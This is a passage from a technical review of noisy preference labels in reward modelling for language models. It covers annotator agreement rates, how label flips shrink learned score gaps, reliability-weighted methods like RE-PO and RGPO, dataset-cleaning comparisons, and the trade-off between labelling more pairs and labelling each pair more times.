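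The contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. If every disagreement came from independent errors and all contractors were equally accurate, 72.6% agreement would mean that each got about 16% of pairs wrong. A perfect reward model would then match about 84% of the labels. The actual reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the labels from other contractors.

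Ouyang and colleagues also report that, to save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. The project therefore had ranked lists, but few items ranked by several contractors, which are needed to estimate each contractor's ability.

### Who labels preference data now

Most recent work trains on pairs rather than ranked lists, and AI models supply many of the labels, partly because their labels are cheaper than human ones. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a human preference label from a commercial service and calculates $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, a ratio of about 600 to one.

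Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combine human and AI labelling. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People labelled a small share under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and AI assistants but required them to make the final judgment themselves. AI models labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs like those the reward model had got wrong. A second stage checked the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement.

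It is still unusual for a second person to judge the same pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* notes that very few public datasets contain several annotations per pair, and tests its method on only two. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and identifies its 227 annotators. The part of HelpSteer2 with repeated labels has 11,824 pairs but doesn't record who gave which label. Nobody seems to have counted how many prompts across the field get more than one annotator, and companies' private data may differ.

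When each pair has only one label, estimates of the error rate depend heavily on assumptions. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put it at 20–40% in commonly used datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which would make SHP's labels barely more accurate than random guessing.

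Estimates of annotator error in the HH-RLHF dataset depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong on 37% of pairs. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong on about 24.5%. If some of the disagreement reflected different values, the error rate was lower still.

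People may not notice when a recorded preference is wrong. Wu asked 50 online workers to choose between two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The workers did not report the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. Asking annotators to justify their choices is therefore a poor way to catch misclicks.

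### How noise changes the scores

Suppose 90% of attentive annotators prefer A to B, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 2.2. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74$$

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap of only 1.05. Inattention has the same effect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who gives the ideal label some of the time and a random one otherwise. Half of the random labels are correct by chance, so clicking at random on 40% of pairs is equivalent to flipping the labels on 20% of them.

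| True preference for A | True gap | Preference after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Uniform noise keeps the answers in the same order but shrinks the largest gaps between their scores the most. The learned gap can't exceed 1.39, however bad B is. A dangerous answer may therefore score only slightly below a mediocre one.

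Random flips also make it harder to detect which answer people prefer. If 20% of labels are flipped, the preferred answer's lead over 50% shrinks to 60% of its true size. For a close pair, establishing the preference then takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels.

When some annotators make more errors than others, the reward model can learn different reward gaps for equally strong preferences. Suppose careful annotators, who flip 5% of labels, handle coding prompts, while careless ones, who flip 30%, handle medical prompts. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1.81 between them on coding prompts and 0.66 on medical ones. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best solution multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e raised to the gap divided by the strength of the penalty. With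 a strength of 1, that factor is 6.1 for coding and 1.9 for medicine, so the language model improves less on medical prompts. If annotators received prompts at random, the reward model would learn roughly the same gap for both, though it would still be smaller than the true one.

Differences in difficulty cause similar distortions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the share of correct labels depends on the product of annotator ability and the spread in quality among the answers. In its example, doubling either one raises the share from 67.5% to 77.8%. Sampling answers that vary more in quality can therefore lower a dataset's error rate, even with the same annotators.

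Shared bias can reverse the order, as in the leaderboard example, where half of the votes came from people who always chose the longer answer. If A is the shorter answer here and half of the labels favor the other answer just because it is longer, A gets only 45% of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of −0.20.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Reward models tolerate a surprising amount of random label noise when judged only by how often they pick the right answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.3% on the RewardBench test after training on HelpSteer2. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when half of the training labels were replaced with random ones, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were.

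*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. But this noise was generated from the Bradley–Terry model, so it mostly affected close pairs and matched the assumptions behind the loss. Careless or biased annotators may make different kinds of errors.

Swapped labels can also shrink the gaps a lot while barely lowering accuracy. Wu trained two small reward models, DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B, on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. In the calculation above, the gap halves at 25% for weak preferences and sooner for strong ones. Gemma's gaps were therefore larger than its labels justified, perhaps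 because it had memorised some of the swapped labels.

Random noise even strengthened a bias toward longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels contained no information about quality.

To see how this affects the output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best of up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as noise increased, and disappeared at 50% noise. Yet every noisy reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The scoring model was also trained on HH-RLHF's doubtful labels, so the test measures departure from that model's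 preferences rather than from human preferences.

Swapping 30% of labels nearly destroyed the signal in the pairs with the smallest gaps but left it mostly intact in those with the largest. This is surprising, since confusing two nearly equal answers should do little harm. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns. A correctly labelled pair with a gap of 3 hardly changes the scores any more, while a close pair still does. But a *mislabelled* easy pair changes the scores more than a mislabelled close one, so the explanation is incomplete. The result also comes from only two small models and one dataset.

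People's labels can be worse than random. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human preferences contradicted the known reward in 60% and 55% of pairs on two simulated control tasks. People may have been judging something other than the programmed reward. Whatever the cause, methods that only reduce the weight of unusual labels wouldn't correct such data.

### Four ways to use several rankings

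When several people have ranked the same list, a developer can train on a single consensus order, on a probability for each order, on a result that weights annotators by ability, or only on the parts that are reasonably certain. The table compares these methods using the five annotators from the first section, three of whom wrote ABC and two BCA. It gives the probability, under each method, that the first answer in each pair is better, assuming annotators judge a pair correctly two times in three. The third row instead assumes that the two who wrote BCA are right 80% of the time.

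| Method | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus order (Kemeny) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probabilities of all orders | 58% | 97% | 85% |
| Probabilities with ability weights | 15% | 99% | 43% |
| Drop pairs below 75% certainty | – | 97% | 85% |

The probabilities preserve the uncertainty about how A and B compare, which the consensus order discards. Dropping only the uncertain pair keeps the other two pairs, whereas discarding the whole list loses them. Weighting annotators by ability changes the result most, so it also causes the largest errors if the ability estimates are wrong.

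The probability that A is truly better can differ greatly from the share of people who prefer it. If 300 of 500 annotators prefer A and their errors are independent, the probability is close to 100%, but the share is only 60%. The probability is the right training target if the other 200 annotators made mistakes, and the share is the right target if they have different tastes. Training on the probability also produces a large score gap when A is almost certainly better, even if it is only slightly better.

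Nobody seems to have compared these methods by training reward models on ranked lists, not even with ParaRank. The available experiments use pairs.

### Estimating reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method first called Robust Preference Optimization, treat the correctness of every label as unknown and estimate it with EM. Let p be the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded preference, and η the annotator's reliability. The expectation step calculates the probability that the label is correct:

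$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The maximisation step trains the language model with weight w on the recorded preference and 1 − w on its opposite. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, the program updates the model and the reliabilities after every small batch.

This method is essentially Crowd-BT with a language model's predictions in place of separate scores for the items. This removes the need for overlap, because the model provides a prediction for every pair that can be compared with the annotator's label. But when the model is wrong, its predictions count as evidence against annotators who disagree with it. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and acknowledge that starting with a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat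 the wrong labels as reliable.

The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the score gap towards the recorded preference when η is 0.9, compared with standard DPO.

| Model's probability p | Estimated correctness w | Push under DPO (1 − p) | Push under RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

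The labels that contradict the model most strongly have the largest effect on training in DPO and almost none in RE-PO. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w flips the direction of training, but by their formulas this happens only for annotators with a reliability below 0.5. For everyone else, w is larger than p, so a suspicious label still trains the model toward the recorded preference, but weakly.

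They tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The figures are win rates corrected for answer length. IPO, SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO. Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain.

| Loss | Mistral-7B: standard | Smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
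| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases, by an average of 3.4 points, and beat label smoothing in six. The largest gain was 7 points, for DPO on Mistral, but changing either the starting reliability or the speed of its updates reduced that gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark.

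These training data didn't identify annotators, so the program treated all labels as coming from one person. The gains therefore can't come from telling careful annotators from careless ones. On MultiPref, where each of the 227 annotators had a separate reliability, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama. A comparison run on MultiPref that gives everyone the same reliability would be needed to show whether the individual reliabilities contributed anything.

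*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* raises the same question. Its method, RGPO, applies the Dawid–Skene step described earlier, then drops pairs that probably have no clear winner and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref. Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, has more difficult prompts.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
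|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the step that estimates reliability. But that step also raised the share of pairs classed as ties, which RGPO discards, from 12% to 29%. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on fewer ambiguous pairs.

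The results on HelpSteer2 make this more likely. That dataset doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers treated the first label on each example as coming from one person, the second as coming from another, and so on. With these invented identities, RGPO improved DPO's win rate by 3.0 points on Llama, slightly more than the 2.8 points with real identities on MultiPref. The researchers found differences between the invented annotators and argue that these still provide useful information. Even so, if the method works equally well without real annotator identities, its results provide little evidence that estimating individual ability is valuable.

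Better use of the labels also didn't always make training worthwhile. On HelpSteer2, SimPO reduced Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6 to 12.3. With RGPO, it was 25.6, still lower than before training.

### Removing and correcting doubtful labels

Developers can also clean a dataset without estimating any annotator's reliability. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The committee in the table consists of six reward models, and a pair counts as doubtful if most of them score the rejected answer above the chosen one.

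| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, remove doubtful pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, flip their labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| One AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Across all methods, removing data raised the score in 19 of 32 cases, while flipping labels raised it in only 3 of 20. Removal by committee was the only method that helped on all four datasets. It also helped in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, though in one of the two exceptions the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Some of the improvement may come from preferences the reward models share, since reward models both selected the data and scored the results. GPT-4o also favoured the models trained on committee-cleaned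 data, but the reported measure counts ties as successes, so 50% is not a neutral result.

Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products that gave no information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth imitating, so swapping the labels doesn't help.

They recommend removing 20–30% of the data, but their figures don't support one rate for every dataset. Removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the score on UltraFeedback at every rate from 10% to 40%. With another measure, based on how much the prompt helps a model predict the answer, removing 10% gave the highest score on three of the four datasets.

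Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that flipping labels can work if there is good evidence that the original label was wrong. They flipped discarded pairs when their human or AI annotators preferred the other answer. Adding the flipped pairs improved the reward model at every stage, and in the final version raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Their results may differ from Yeh and Li's because one procedure is better than the other at separating wrong labels from bad prompts.

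Data quality mattered more than quantity in this project. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while a preliminary version trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model. The researchers also varied the help annotators received.

| Data used | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Initial data only | 71.0 |
| Plus labels from people who saw only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
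| Plus labels from people who also saw guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| Plus labels from people who could also use search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Guidelines clarify the criteria, and search engines supply knowledge that annotators lack. Together they raised the gain from human labels from 0.4 to 3.2 points, which is larger than most of the gains from reweighting labels in the experiments above, although the benchmarks differ.

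Advice on difficult pairs seems contradictory. Cao and colleagues describe a 2025 method that removes examples too difficult for the model to learn. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) instead recommends spending a limited budget on pairs with small predicted gaps. But it used a simulated annotator, and people make most of their mistakes on these pairs. Difficult pairs may help training most when labeled correctly and harm it most when labeled wrongly, which would make them the best pairs to send to a second annotator or an expert.

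### More prompts or more labels per prompt

Asking several people about each pair makes the labels more accurate but leaves money for fewer pairs. Suppose the budget covers 30,000 labels, annotators are right on 75% of pairs, and the reward model can combine evidence from different prompts. A pair whose label is correct with probability q then gives about as much information as (2q − 1)² perfectly labelled pairs, by the same reasoning that gave the factor of 2.8 above.

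| Labels per pair | Number of pairs | Majority label correct | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 84% | 4,700 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 90% | 3,800 |

Labeling each pair once is the best choice here, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. Labeling the same pair several times does worse partly because only the majority label is kept, which treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Keeping every vote reduces the gap, but labeling new prompts still adds more variety.

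Direct evidence from preference data is scarce. In a related task, *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search systems with a fixed number of labels and found that one relevant passage for each of many queries worked better than several passages for fewer queries. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied test sets instead of training data. With a fixed number of simulated comparisons, more answers per prompt made the test better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but the benefit diminished quickly. More answers per prompt did not significantly improve predictions of reinforcement learning results.

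The calculation changes if prompts are expensive, for instance because doctors must write them, or if the labels will serve as a test set, where every wrong label counts against a correct model. It also assumes that annotators' errors are random rather than shared.

Estimating annotator ability requires a shared set of items, which would only slightly reduce the value of the labels. Of the 30,000 labels, 27,000 could go to separate pairs and 3,000 to 600 shared pairs with five labels each. By the measure in the table, this is worth about 7,100 perfect labels, 5% less than labeling 30,000 pairs once each. With 25 annotators, each would label 120 of the shared pairs, which is enough to find people who click at random but not to rank careful annotators precisely.
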